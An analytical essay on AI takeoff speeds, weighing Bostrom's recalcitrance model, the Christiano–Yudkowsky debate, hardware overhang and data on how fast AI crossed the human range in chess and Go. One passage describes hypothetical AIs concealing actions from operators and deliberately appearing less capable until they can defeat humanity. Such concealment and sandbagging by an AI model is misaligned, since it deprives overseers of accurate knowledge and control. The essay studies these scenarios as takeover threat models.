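# Does a sharp AI takeoff require much weaker predecessors and neglected hardware optimisation?

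## The argument and its two assumptions

An artificial intelligence (AI) *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. Nobody knows how long one would last. The best-known discussion of the question is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post introducing the relevant chapter to an online reading group, summarises his three cases: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length matters because it limits which responses are possible. For example, a legislature that could do a good deal during a ten-year takeoff could do almost nothing during one that lasted an afternoon.

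A *sharp* takeoff here means one that lasts days to about two years, with little sign of it in what earlier systems could do. In Bostrom's terms, that covers the slow end of "fast" and the quick end of "moderate". One argument for such a takeoff requires that the systems just before human-level AI were much weaker, and that developers had neglected large gains available from existing computers. Once human-level AI exists, someone quickly makes those gains and AI ability rises sharply. Critics answer that developers would have made the gains before AI reached human level.

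Some people worried about AI have used this idea to argue for advancing AI as quickly as possible, so that the smartest systems always need nearly all the world's computing hardware and no idle stock builds up for a later system to exploit. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* rejects that reasoning. It is a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares against building superintelligent AI. The page adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the argument in 2023 to justify the company's speed.

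### Fast, discontinuous, local

Writers often conflate three properties of a takeoff. A takeoff is *fast* if it takes little calendar time. It is *discontinuous* if ability departs from the trend that earlier systems followed. It is *local* if a single project gets far ahead of all the others.

The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* mostly distinguishes fast progress from discontinuous progress. Its example is world economic output over the last 10,000 years, which fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising. The industrial revolution continues that curve, although it looks sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay calls such growth continuous but fast. It uses "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a jump in what AI can do or in how fast it improves. The researcher Paul Christiano expects progress that is continuous in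 this sense but still fast, with very powerful AI arriving some years before incredibly powerful AI. *If Anyone Builds It* gives an example from biology, the passage from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence, which was gradual throughout but far too fast for other animals to adapt.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes a remark by Grace, who usually uses "discontinuity" to mean that one system does much better than the previous system, rather than that a single system jumps during its own development. If a model improves abruptly halfway through development but ends up only slightly better than last year's, people outside the laboratory see no jump. The relevant quantity is therefore the *predecessor gap*, which is the difference, on a stated measure, between the first human-level system and the best system shortly before it. The measure has to be stated because the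 same two systems could be ten points apart on an exam, a factor of ten apart in cost per task and a year apart in time.

On locality, the economist Robin Hanson has doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, including in a review of Bostrom's book. A commenter in the reading group adds that quick growth would not establish locality, because a huge project may still trade with the rest of society and rely on other people's innovations while rival AI projects grow just as fast. The argument from untaken gains requires speed and a break in the trend, but not locality, because if every developer had left the same gains untaken, all of them could advance suddenly together.

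### Training, running and compute

Current AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers. In *training*, developers pass huge amounts of text or other data through the network, and a program adjusts the numbers after each batch to reduce errors. For a large system, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. *Running* the system means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Running one copy takes only a small part of the hardware used for training.

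*Compute* is the amount of calculation that either activity uses. A better method gets further on the same number of calculations, so raw counts are misleading when methods improve. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how few calculations a method needs to reach a given ability, whatever chip it runs on. *Effective compute* is the number of calculations used, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, a training run that uses 10^24 calculations and a method ten times as efficient as those of the reference date has an effective compute of 10^25. *Hardware optimisation* means changing software so that existing chips get through its calculations faster, even if the method needs as many of them as before.

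A *hardware overhang* exists if, when the software first works, there are already enough computers to run many copies of it, or to run it faster or at a larger scale. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines it in nearly the same way, but emphasises new algorithms that use existing machines far better than the old ones did. The difference in computing power between training an AI and running it is enough to create some overhang. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that if the bottleneck is the computing power to build an AI, the end of training frees a large stock of hardware to run copies of it. The size of this overhang has to be measured, but it arises even if nobody has neglected anything. The previous system's developers also had a training cluster available when they finished, so this overhang alone gives no reason to expect a break in the trend.

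*Human-level ability* means doing a given kind of intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. The date at which AI reaches it depends on which work is meant and at what cost. Computers overtook the best chess players in the 1990s but began to write useful programs of any length only in the 2020s, and AI is still ahead of people in some kinds of work and behind them in others. "When AI reached human level" therefore refers to a range of dates. Bostrom's diagram simplifies this by showing the human baseline as a single line, which the curve of AI ability crosses. The argument depends on that simplification, because a leap that begins at human level needs a specific moment to begin.

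### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom models progress with one equation:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

*Optimisation power* is the effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve, so low recalcitrance means easy gains. The rate of progress is the first divided by the second, so if effort doubles and difficulty halves, progress is four times as fast. Grace calls this relation true by definition. A commenter asked why it should be a quotient, given that Bostrom introduces it merely as a monotonic function (one that only ever rises or only ever falls as an input grows). Neither remark does the relation much harm, but it yields predictions only when combined with claims about how effort and difficulty will change around human level.

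On difficulty, Bostrom goes through the ways of raising intelligence one at a time. Public health and diet have steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are hard to improve: a vast effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. For AI, recalcitrance could be much lower, and Bostrom has three main reasons:

- **Spare hardware.** A project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. In the longer run chips improve, and the installed stock may grow quickly if demand from AI pushes up prices.
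- **Unread human text.** Civilisation has already produced the content. A smart AI might read the whole internet fast and come out much better for it.
- **A missing last insight.** If much else is ready and only one key idea is lacking, its discovery could bring a large gain for little further effort.

Bostrom makes two further points about algorithms. If a system always relies on the better of two components, its rate of improvement may change abruptly when the faster-improving component moves ahead. People may also overlook progress among systems that all seem stupid to them. A commenter objected that these points explain how an observer could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not how recalcitrance would become low. The objection seems right, because in both cases someone who had watched the neglected component would have seen the growth coming.

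Bostrom expects effort to rise as well, because human-level AI attracts interest and investment, and past a point he calls *crossover* the system makes most of the improvements to itself. He concludes from rising effort and probably falling difficulty that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* quotes the chapter's concession that the base rate for a transition of this speed and size is zero, with no precedent "outside myth and religion".

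### The argument in premises

Bostrom was not alone in giving weight to untaken gains. *AI Takeoff*, an archived wiki article, credits Yudkowsky with naming large resource overhangs among the things that would make a hard takeoff more likely. Stated on its own, the argument has three premises:

1. The systems just before the first human-level one were much weaker than it.
2. Large, cheap gains remained when it arrived.
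3. Nobody could have taken those gains earlier, or nobody would have.

So someone takes the gains soon after AI reaches human level, and its ability rises sharply. This argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the predecessors were much weaker. The second, which combines premises 2 and 3, is that the gains were already available but nobody had taken them.

Bostrom sets the case out differently, in a chapter that Grace reconstructs as a ten-step argument. Neglected gains matter mainly to the claim that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level. In the remaining steps, effort rises, and the ratio of effort to difficulty stays high until crossover, after which the AI's own growing capacity drives its improvement. Grace did not think the argument held, and found its most controversial step to be the claim that a high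 ratio before crossover will produce explosive growth unless crossover is close anyway. A reader can therefore reject the assumption about neglect and still expect a fast takeoff on other grounds, mainly that AI could automate AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop of this kind that runs on existing hardware, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out the mathematics.

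An invented case shows how much turns on timing. Suppose that some piece of work needs 1,000 units of useful calculation per second, that each chip yields one unit, and that a rewrite of the software would make each chip yield ten. A developer who skips the rewrite reaches human level at this work with 1,000 chips. The rewrite then takes six months, say, and at the end of it the same chips run ten copies of the system where there was one. A developer who does the rewrite first gets there with 100 chips, presumably sooner, and has no tenfold gain left to come. The rewrite is worth the same in both histories. In one it makes a jump after human level, and in the other it brings human level forward. (Whether ten copies amount to greater ability, or only to more of the same, is a further question that the word "leaps" passes over.)

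### The reading group's objection

In an October 2014 comment under Grace's post, one participant responded to Bostrom's remark that a human-level intelligence able to read very fast would quickly learn a lot on the internet. The commenter asked why anyone would have such a system that had not already read most of the internet while it was a stupider system learning to read. Hardware raises the same difficulty. A human-level project that used very few machines could buy many more, but if machines are cheap, helpful and able to replace good software to some extent, it would be surprising if the project were not already using a lot of them. The reserves of unread text and additional hardware would be huge for an AI that appeared fully formed at human level, but an AI that gets there by steps will probably have already used up every reserve that does not take human-level intelligence to exploit.

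Events have supported the commenter's view about reading. Language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting the next piece of a text, learned to read by training on a large share of the public web. They took in this text while they still wrote worse than a competent adult.

The best reply in the thread came from a commenter who also answered it. The reply was that the ability to use these resources might arrive in one jump. Sub-human systems might be unable to read at all, or the correct algorithm might be so unlike the usual mixture of machine learning and plentiful hardware that it does nothing until it suddenly works. But the commenter added that the resource overhang cannot explain this new discontinuity. Such a threshold would make premise 3 true, since nobody *could* have taken the gains earlier, but the argument would then have to assume a jump on separate grounds. The commenter's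 answer leaves open whether such thresholds exist. If a new kind of AI did work suddenly, idle machines and unread text would make the jump bigger, but they are not evidence that a jump will happen.

The same commenter tried a second defence, that human-level intelligence might open up resources no weaker system could reach, because it can earn or steal money. The commenter thought this applied to nine men in a basement but not to a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which can buy what it wants without the AI's help. Today's leading developers are much closer to the Manhattan Project in this respect.

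Another participant thought the objection missed Bostrom's point. They argued that if a machine already has the advantage in speed and hardware, and only the quality of its thinking improves, it will have passed human ability overall by the time that quality matches a human's. This may well be true, but the machine was using its speed and hardware all along. The defence therefore gives up premise 2, and people would probably have noticed the machine's overall ability rising for some time beforehand.

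One comment also doubted the missing last insight, calling it conceivable but rare on a large scale. It saw no particular connection to intelligence, since the same could be said of any project. Another comment argued that developers would probably have used up the hardware and content overhangs by the time AI reached human level, and that these are one-off events anyway. It concluded that the chapter's case for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power.

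The participant who began the exchange about computers had worked in database design and reckoned that software optimisation frequently makes a program a thousand times faster. On this view, perhaps two years of work could speed up a new AI by that much, and a government or large company could buy or rent enough machines to gain another factor of a thousand. Together these would give a millionfold gain without any self-improvement by the AI. A respondent asked why much of this optimisation would not have happened before AI reached human level, and whether the estimate assumed a sharp jump from a much worse previous system.

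The participant replied that programmers first want something that works, so they use whatever code a library offers and tune for speed only after proving the concept. In one example, combining database tables let queries that had been too slow to finish run in a few seconds. A specialised algorithm for matrices made up mostly of zeros had brought a similar gain. This is the "nobody would have" form of premise 3, and it is a fair description of a first prototype. It fits less well with the participant's own example of an AI on $100 million worth of hardware, where a tenfold speed-up before completion would save $90 million. A thousandfold gain also does not guarantee an overhang because, as someone pointed out in another comment, for any system without an overhang there is a system a thousand times less efficient that also lacks one.

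Another comment gave evidence that hardware gains can go unused for a long time. Software takes years to exploit new chip features fully, and Mark Cerny, the lead architect of the PlayStation 4 games console, had remarked that people spent eight years learning the previous console's processor in depth. This delay is good evidence for premise 2 but a problem for a sharp takeoff, which requires the gains to be made within about two years. The participant who estimated a thousandfold speed-up also said it might not be available if the last step to human-level AI consists of linking several components that engineers have improved steadily for many years.

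## Whether a sharp takeoff needs much weaker predecessors

The argument's first premise is that the systems just before the first human-level one were much weaker than it. Whether this is true can depend on the measure, such as test scores, the economic value of the systems' work, the cost of doing the same work, or the months of progress between them.

### One pair of systems, several gaps

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are language models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025), a post on the Redwood Research blog, compares their results on exams that many people also take. It measures the results in *standard deviations*, which describe how widely people's results spread. Someone one standard deviation above the middle does better than 84% of people, and someone two above does better than 98%.

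| Measure | Difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and maths | 0.5 standard deviations |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 |
| LSAT | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 |
| Price per token (a word or part of a word) at release | GPT-4 about 20 times dearer |
| Effective compute | GPT-4 about 10 to 30 times more |

Whether GPT-3.5 was much weaker than GPT-4 depends on the measure. The gap is small on the SAT and nearly four times as large in calculus. GPT-4 cost more for any task that both could do, but no amount of spending on GPT-3.5 would have helped with a task it could not do. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, which makes the gap roughly 10 to 15 months of ordinary progress.

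Economic value can diverge from the other measures even more. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a hypothetical example in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. An AI starts with an IQ of 0.1, which triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about a slightly better benchmark result. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. In both years, the AI reaches three times the IQ its predecessor had twelve months earlier, but only the second increase matters to people outside the field.

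The GPT models have prompted a real dispute of this kind. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the debate that Alexander describes, pointed out that they mostly continued an existing trend in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that a perplexity score didn't show in advance what a model with that score could do. A model with one score turned out to be useful, while a model with a slightly worse score was largely useless. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose perplexity falls by one point a year, and which is useless at 80 but able to take over the world at 79.

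Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in that debate, was not persuaded. He said that if perplexity is the wrong measure, he would happily predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it or any benchmark in current use. Anyone who rejects all of these, he said, should propose another measure. This seems a fair demand, because it is hard to argue for or against a jump that shows up on no measure anyone can name.

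### Christiano's argument and his test

The case against much weaker predecessors comes mainly from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of incredibly powerful AI first.
2. The slightly worse version is nearly as useful. It would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
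3. So AI transforms the world before the most powerful systems arrive.

The first premise depends partly on how investors behave. Suppose a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform the world, because they would have earned enormous profits in those six months. The more powerful AI could appear without such a predecessor only if every investor had passed up this opportunity.

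Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Without that ordering, the test would be trivial. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary.

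AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, applied the same ratio to the past, looking for times when world output doubled without first completing a doubling that took four times as long. The only apparent cases fall between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC. The industrial revolution was clearly not an exception. This is good evidence that world output seldom doubles quickly without a slower doubling first, though estimates of output in 4,000 BC are rough, and the apparent exceptions coincide with the spread of farming.

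A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still be very disruptive. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI can replace people entirely, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output reaches 1, and takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output was 1/81, or about 1% of human output. The total therefore rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling. This meets the test, even though AI went from almost nothing to half the economy in four years and was still only a ninth of human output two years before the two were equal.

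The model is also sensitive to the growth rate. If AI output quadruples each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only half of human output, and the total has grown by only about half in the preceding four years. This curve therefore fails the test, although it is no less smooth than the one in the first case. The test measures the curve's steepness at least as much as whether it has a break.

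Output can also be a poor measure of what AI can do because AI's impact on the world can lag behind its capabilities. *Takeoff speeds report*, which sets out a model of takeoff published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, treats takeoff in capabilities separately from takeoff in impact. If law and habit delay the impact for years, output is weak evidence of how good the predecessors were.

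### Precursors that exist but do not matter

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then argued in a chat room. Yudkowsky granted that something slightly worse nearly always comes first. About an hour before physicists at the University of Chicago got a nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, they had a pile just short of doing so. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but those were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

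These replies dispute Christiano's second premise but not his first. Yudkowsky thinks the second premise conflates two conversions, from technology to ability and from ability to effect, and that neither has to be smooth.

On the first conversion, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may have far less than 95% of the ability. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he thinks added little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. (Christiano thinks he overstates the break.)

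A real gain in ability may change nothing for a while. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months. An AI that could hide most but not all of its actions from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, whereas one that could hide everything might act. Alexander describes an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and calculates that it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to wait a year and appear less capable than it is. People would see a period of disappointing progress followed by a catastrophe.

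In the vaccine case, slow regulators leave the predecessors unused, but anybody who tests them can see how good they are. This is a reason to distrust economic output as a warning sign, but it does not show that the predecessors are weak, as the argument requires. Concealment is worse because the tests would be misleading too. Even then, the predecessor would be strong, and the shock would come from people not knowing it.

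Christiano accepts that a new prototype sometimes leaps ahead, but he expects this where few people have been trying. An individual project can jump when somebody finds its one bad setting, and a field can jump when a large laboratory takes over from lone programmers. Such leaps should be much rarer at the leading edge of an industry that has spent trillions of dollars, because it has already made the easy improvements. He also argues that if some system could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have reached that level first.

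Yudkowsky replied that big advances often happen outside the areas that get most of the money. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of that size was building anything much like it. He could accept a world with a trillion dollars of AI research in which the decisive system was a strange prototype outside the main line of research.

AI has since attracted investment on the scale Christiano had in mind. This is some evidence for his side, since he predicted it and Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical. It does not settle whether the decisive prototype will come from the crowded part of the field, and the two men found it very hard to agree on anything that would. As Alexander puts it, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until we suddenly die, so their predictions are the same until that point.

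Much of the rest of the exchange was about which past events AI most resembles. Yudkowsky preferred nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and Bitcoin, while Christiano preferred chess programs, ships, computers and world output. There are enough examples on both sides to support either conclusion. One example got far more attention than the others because it is about intelligence itself.

### Chimpanzees and humans

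A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts, with no extra module for engineering. Alexander compares this with the earlier step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, which also multiplied the number of neurons by about four but produced nothing very interesting. The next fourfold increase led to language, mathematics, guns and spaceships. If AI developers keep making their models bigger by similar steps, one step might produce a similar jump in ability, and the model before it would look about as threatening as a chimpanzee.

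It was also quick, by some standards. Chimpanzees and humans diverged about seven million years ago, and complex animals have been common for roughly 500 million years. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which dates from a conference at Dartmouth College in the mid-1950s, was about one year when Alexander wrote. He calls this comparison very forced, and it is hard to see why the two histories should be proportional. But a chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so a jump from that level to human level in a year would fail Christiano's test.

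Christiano accepts that the change was abrupt but explains it differently. Evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving descendants, and most of what they do to that end has little to do with using technology, doing science or accumulating culture. So it would not be surprising if some simple changes that selection had not favoured would make chimpanzees much better at those skills. Progress is steady on the trait being selected but can be very uneven on others. AI developers are selecting for usefulness, so usefulness should improve steadily.

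Alexander's analogy is a company that makes brilliant products for years but has never set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from nothing to millions overnight. This requires a chief executive with a strange lack of interest in profit.

This is the argument from untaken gains again, applied to evolution. If Christiano is right, chimpanzees were weak in the respects that later mattered because evolution had not yet made the available gains. By the same reasoning, if developers take the easy improvements as they go, the system just before the first human-level AI should not be much weaker.

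Yudkowsky agreed that the path should look different when people deliberately aim for general ability. But he thinks human evolution still shows that there must be designs for which a small change opens up a huge range of new abilities at once. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and it got from chimpanzees to humans without adding very many. He thinks AI developers might come across such a design.

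That seems right, but it only establishes that such designs exist. Whether developers reach one suddenly depends on how well they search, and the evidence on that is mixed. Researchers can overlook a good idea for a long time, as many of them did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique in 1969. Developers also cannot train directly for usefulness. They train a model to predict text, for example, and hope that it picks up useful skills, which makes their position a bit more like evolution's than Christiano's account suggests. However, they do look at the results and keep the more useful models, whereas evolution never selected for ability in science or technology.

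A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* thinks the most important human advantage over chimpanzees was the ability to pass on and accumulate knowledge through language. They see this as closer to a yes-or-no difference than one of degree, because chimpanzees teach each other very little. AIs could be much better at it than people are, but the commenter doubts that going from good to excellent would matter as much as going from almost nothing to something. If so, today's language models already have the ability that chimpanzees mostly lack, and the chimpanzee case is a poor guide to what happens next.

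### Threshold effects

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now makes the point more generally. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines a *threshold effect* as a large change in results from a little more of the same underlying stuff, so results can change sharply without a sudden change in what produces them.

Nuclear fission is the standard example of a small change leading to a very different outcome. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads to an average of *k* new neutrons, and *k* rises smoothly as physicists add more uranium. One neutron becomes *k* in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. If *k* is 0.999, an average of 0.00005 neutrons are left after 10,000 generations. If *k* is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, there are about 22,000 and the number is still rising.

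The same arithmetic shows that there can be warning before a threshold is reached. Below the threshold, the total number of neutrons descended from the first one, counting the first, is 1/(1 − *k*). That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so anybody counting neutrons would see the total rise sharply well before the reaction became self-sustaining. Similar arithmetic may apply to culture. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives for about ten learners on average, and at 95% it survives for twenty. That small improvement in teaching would make knowledge last twice as long, and an improvement of the same size would have a larger effect if copying were already more reliable.

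With AI, nobody knows what to measure. *If Anyone Builds It* lists communication, abstract thought and a mixture of many factors as possible causes of the human breakthrough, and concedes that the cause might be something nobody has thought of. An AI might cross a similar threshold by being only three or four times larger, or it might need better long-term memory, or a new design and ten years of research. The feedback loop that starts once AIs can build better AIs could also be a threshold. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that someone inspecting primate brains could not have told which ones would lead to a moon landing.

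Some of this concerns ignorance more than thresholds, and ignorance is little reason to expect a jump in any particular year. The size example is even slight evidence against a jump from size alone. According to the same website, the GPT models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion parameters to perhaps 1.8 trillion. That equals five successive fourfold increases, each as large as the increase from chimpanzee to human, and none had comparable results, though the next might.

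Alexander had a similar doubt about gaps in general. Someone who has walked a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau and met three cliffs should not assume that the biggest cliff is just out of sight. It could be, but only specific evidence would make that likely. He also found the comparison with fission confusing, because intelligence has no obvious counterpart to neutrons dying out. An AI that can reliably improve itself at all is in some sense past the threshold, and the important question then is how long each improvement takes.

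The website's main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on a sudden jump. The website uses thresholds to argue against waiting until AI is visibly a little better than people at everything, since there might be very little time left by then.

### How quickly a steady trend crosses the human range

A takeoff could be fast even without a threshold. All it takes is a steady trend that is steep compared with the distance between ordinary and outstanding people. The time it takes is:

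*time to cross a range = range in standard deviations / (standard deviations gained per tenfold increase in effective compute × tenfold increases per year)*

In a profession with two million members, the distance from the middle to just above the best member is about five standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that AI gains about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, and that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, or about 1.2 tenfold increases. At that rate, AI would cross the distance in 5 / (1.2 × 1.2), or about three and a half years. If each tenfold increase brought five standard deviations instead, it would take ten months. With twentyfold growth a year, the first figure would fall to 3.2 years and the second to nine months.

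It is then easy to work out how good last year's system was when this year's first equals the best person in the profession:

| Standard deviations per tenfold | Time to cross the range | Rank of the system one year earlier, out of two million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.5 years | about 370th |
| 2.1 | 2 years | about 13,000th |
| 5 | 10 months | about 1,700,000th |

In the bottom row, the system that matches the world's best had a predecessor a year earlier that was worse than most of the profession. That predecessor was much weaker by any ordinary standard, yet progress stayed on trend throughout. Crossings become quick enough to count as sharp in their timing at roughly the middle row, which requires a little over two standard deviations per tenfold increase, less than twice Greenblatt's estimate.

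He acknowledges that his estimate is very uncertain. It comes partly from the exam results above, which improved by about one standard deviation for 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved at a similar rate. Their results on competitive programming and on a mathematics competition rose by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, each time with what he guesses was ten times the compute.

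The Redwood Research post also gives two reasons to suspect a higher number. First, the record of AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program, suggests two to four standard deviations. Second, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or about 12% by volume, have IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in volume is about twenty steps of 12%, so it would add six standard deviations of IQ if the relation held that far. AI developers with ten times the compute use only part of it for a bigger model and the rest for more data, so the comparable figure for AI might be three. Extrapolating from 12% to tenfold is a big stretch, and Greenblatt puts more weight on what AI systems have done. He does expect AI to move closer to the steeper curve eventually, at least once it is well beyond human level. That would speed up the takeoff itself more than the approach to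 it.

Unlike the sharp takeoff in the original argument, a quick crossing of this kind would be something people could see coming. If the rate were already five standard deviations per tenfold increase, AI would also have moved quickly through the lower part of the human range, and anyone plotting the results would know. For the crossing to be a surprise, the rate would have to rise suddenly near human level, which would be a break in the trend that needs an explanation.

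New methods are an obvious candidate for causing a sharp takeoff, since they can produce large gains at once. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match o1 on tests of science and mathematics. That gain came from essentially one new idea and equals about ten months of normal growth at Greenblatt's rate. It is substantial, but several gains of this size would have to arrive together to cross the human range in one step.

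The Open Philanthropy model works in much the same way, but measures the range in tenfold increases. The range runs from AI that can automate 20% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them. In one set of estimates, the middle case is 3.5 tenfold increases at 1.3 a year, which takes about three years. The aggressive case is one tenfold increase at two a year, which takes six months, and the conservative case is eight at one every two years, which takes sixteen years. None of these cases includes a jump. The spread from six months to sixteen years comes entirely from uncertainty about how wide the range is and how fast AI will move through it.

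People also disagree about how much a few years of roughly human-level AI would matter. *The Problem*, which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, claimed that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. A commenter objected that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essays, programming and recognising dogs in photographs. One of the institute's defenders agreed that the wording was exaggerated, and suggested saying that people usually cease to be competitive within a handful of years. The commenter thought this changed the argument considerably, because three years with AIs about as good as people at software engineering and AI research would leave the world in a very different position when far stronger ones arrived, and would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another participant doubted that anybody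 could predict such a period well enough to rely on it, and preferred to work towards a pause.

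## How much weaker earlier systems have been

Games are a good place to look for large gaps between AI systems and their predecessors, because people and programs have competed at them for decades. AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. It has made similar estimates for recognising what is in a photograph, over a narrower range.

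| Task | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) to above the best human rating (2006) | about 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner (about 1956) to roughly the champion's level (1994) | about 38 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) to above the best human (2017) | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

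Chess has the most useful data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which convert the difference between two players into an expected result. If the stronger player leads by *d* points, then:

*expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. The first complete chess program, in 1957, was rated about 800, typical of a beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, when the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Programs therefore gained an average of 43 points a year, so in a typical year the best program would have scored only about 56% against the best one from the year before.

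The time chess programs took to cross the range of human skill depends on the start and end points chosen. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before any program had a higher rating than the best human. If the crossing starts at professional level, a rating of about 2,200, it takes 16 years at the average rate of improvement instead of 49. The early ratings are also doubtful, since the 1957 figure comes from an unsourced graph. But no plausible correction would reduce the time to the two years of a sharp takeoff.

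The other estimates are rougher. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies partly on a rise in IBM's share price after shareholders saw a 1956 program to infer that the program played at beginner level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) covers progress only up to high professional level, not up to the best player. AI Impacts' (2020) estimate of three years for photographs covers only the gap between an untrained and a trained person, and most people are good at recognising things in photographs without training.

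Much of the progress in Go came late, though it looks gradual in the table. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts beginner level before 1987 and superhuman play in 2017. DeepMind produced four versions of AlphaGo in the last two years of that period. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports ratings for all four from one tournament, and *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) gives an approximate rating for Crazy Stone, an older program.

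| Program | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, October 2017 | 5,185 |

By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Lee could expect to win about one game in 600 against AlphaGo Master, which appeared only ten months later. So in Go, on playing strength, the predecessors really were much weaker. Christiano would expect this when a large laboratory takes over a problem from small teams, which makes it weaker evidence about a field that already has heavy investment. It was also less of a surprise than it seemed. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the existing trend and predicted superhuman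 play within four years, which was only slightly too early. (Progress then slowed for a while, so the same method would probably have given a later date just before AlphaGo.)

### Inside one training run

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, starting with random moves and playing against itself. Before each move it ran a look-ahead search, which usually found a better move than its neural network would have picked alone. The training program then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network made later searches stronger, and this cycle continued for 4.9 million games over about three days.

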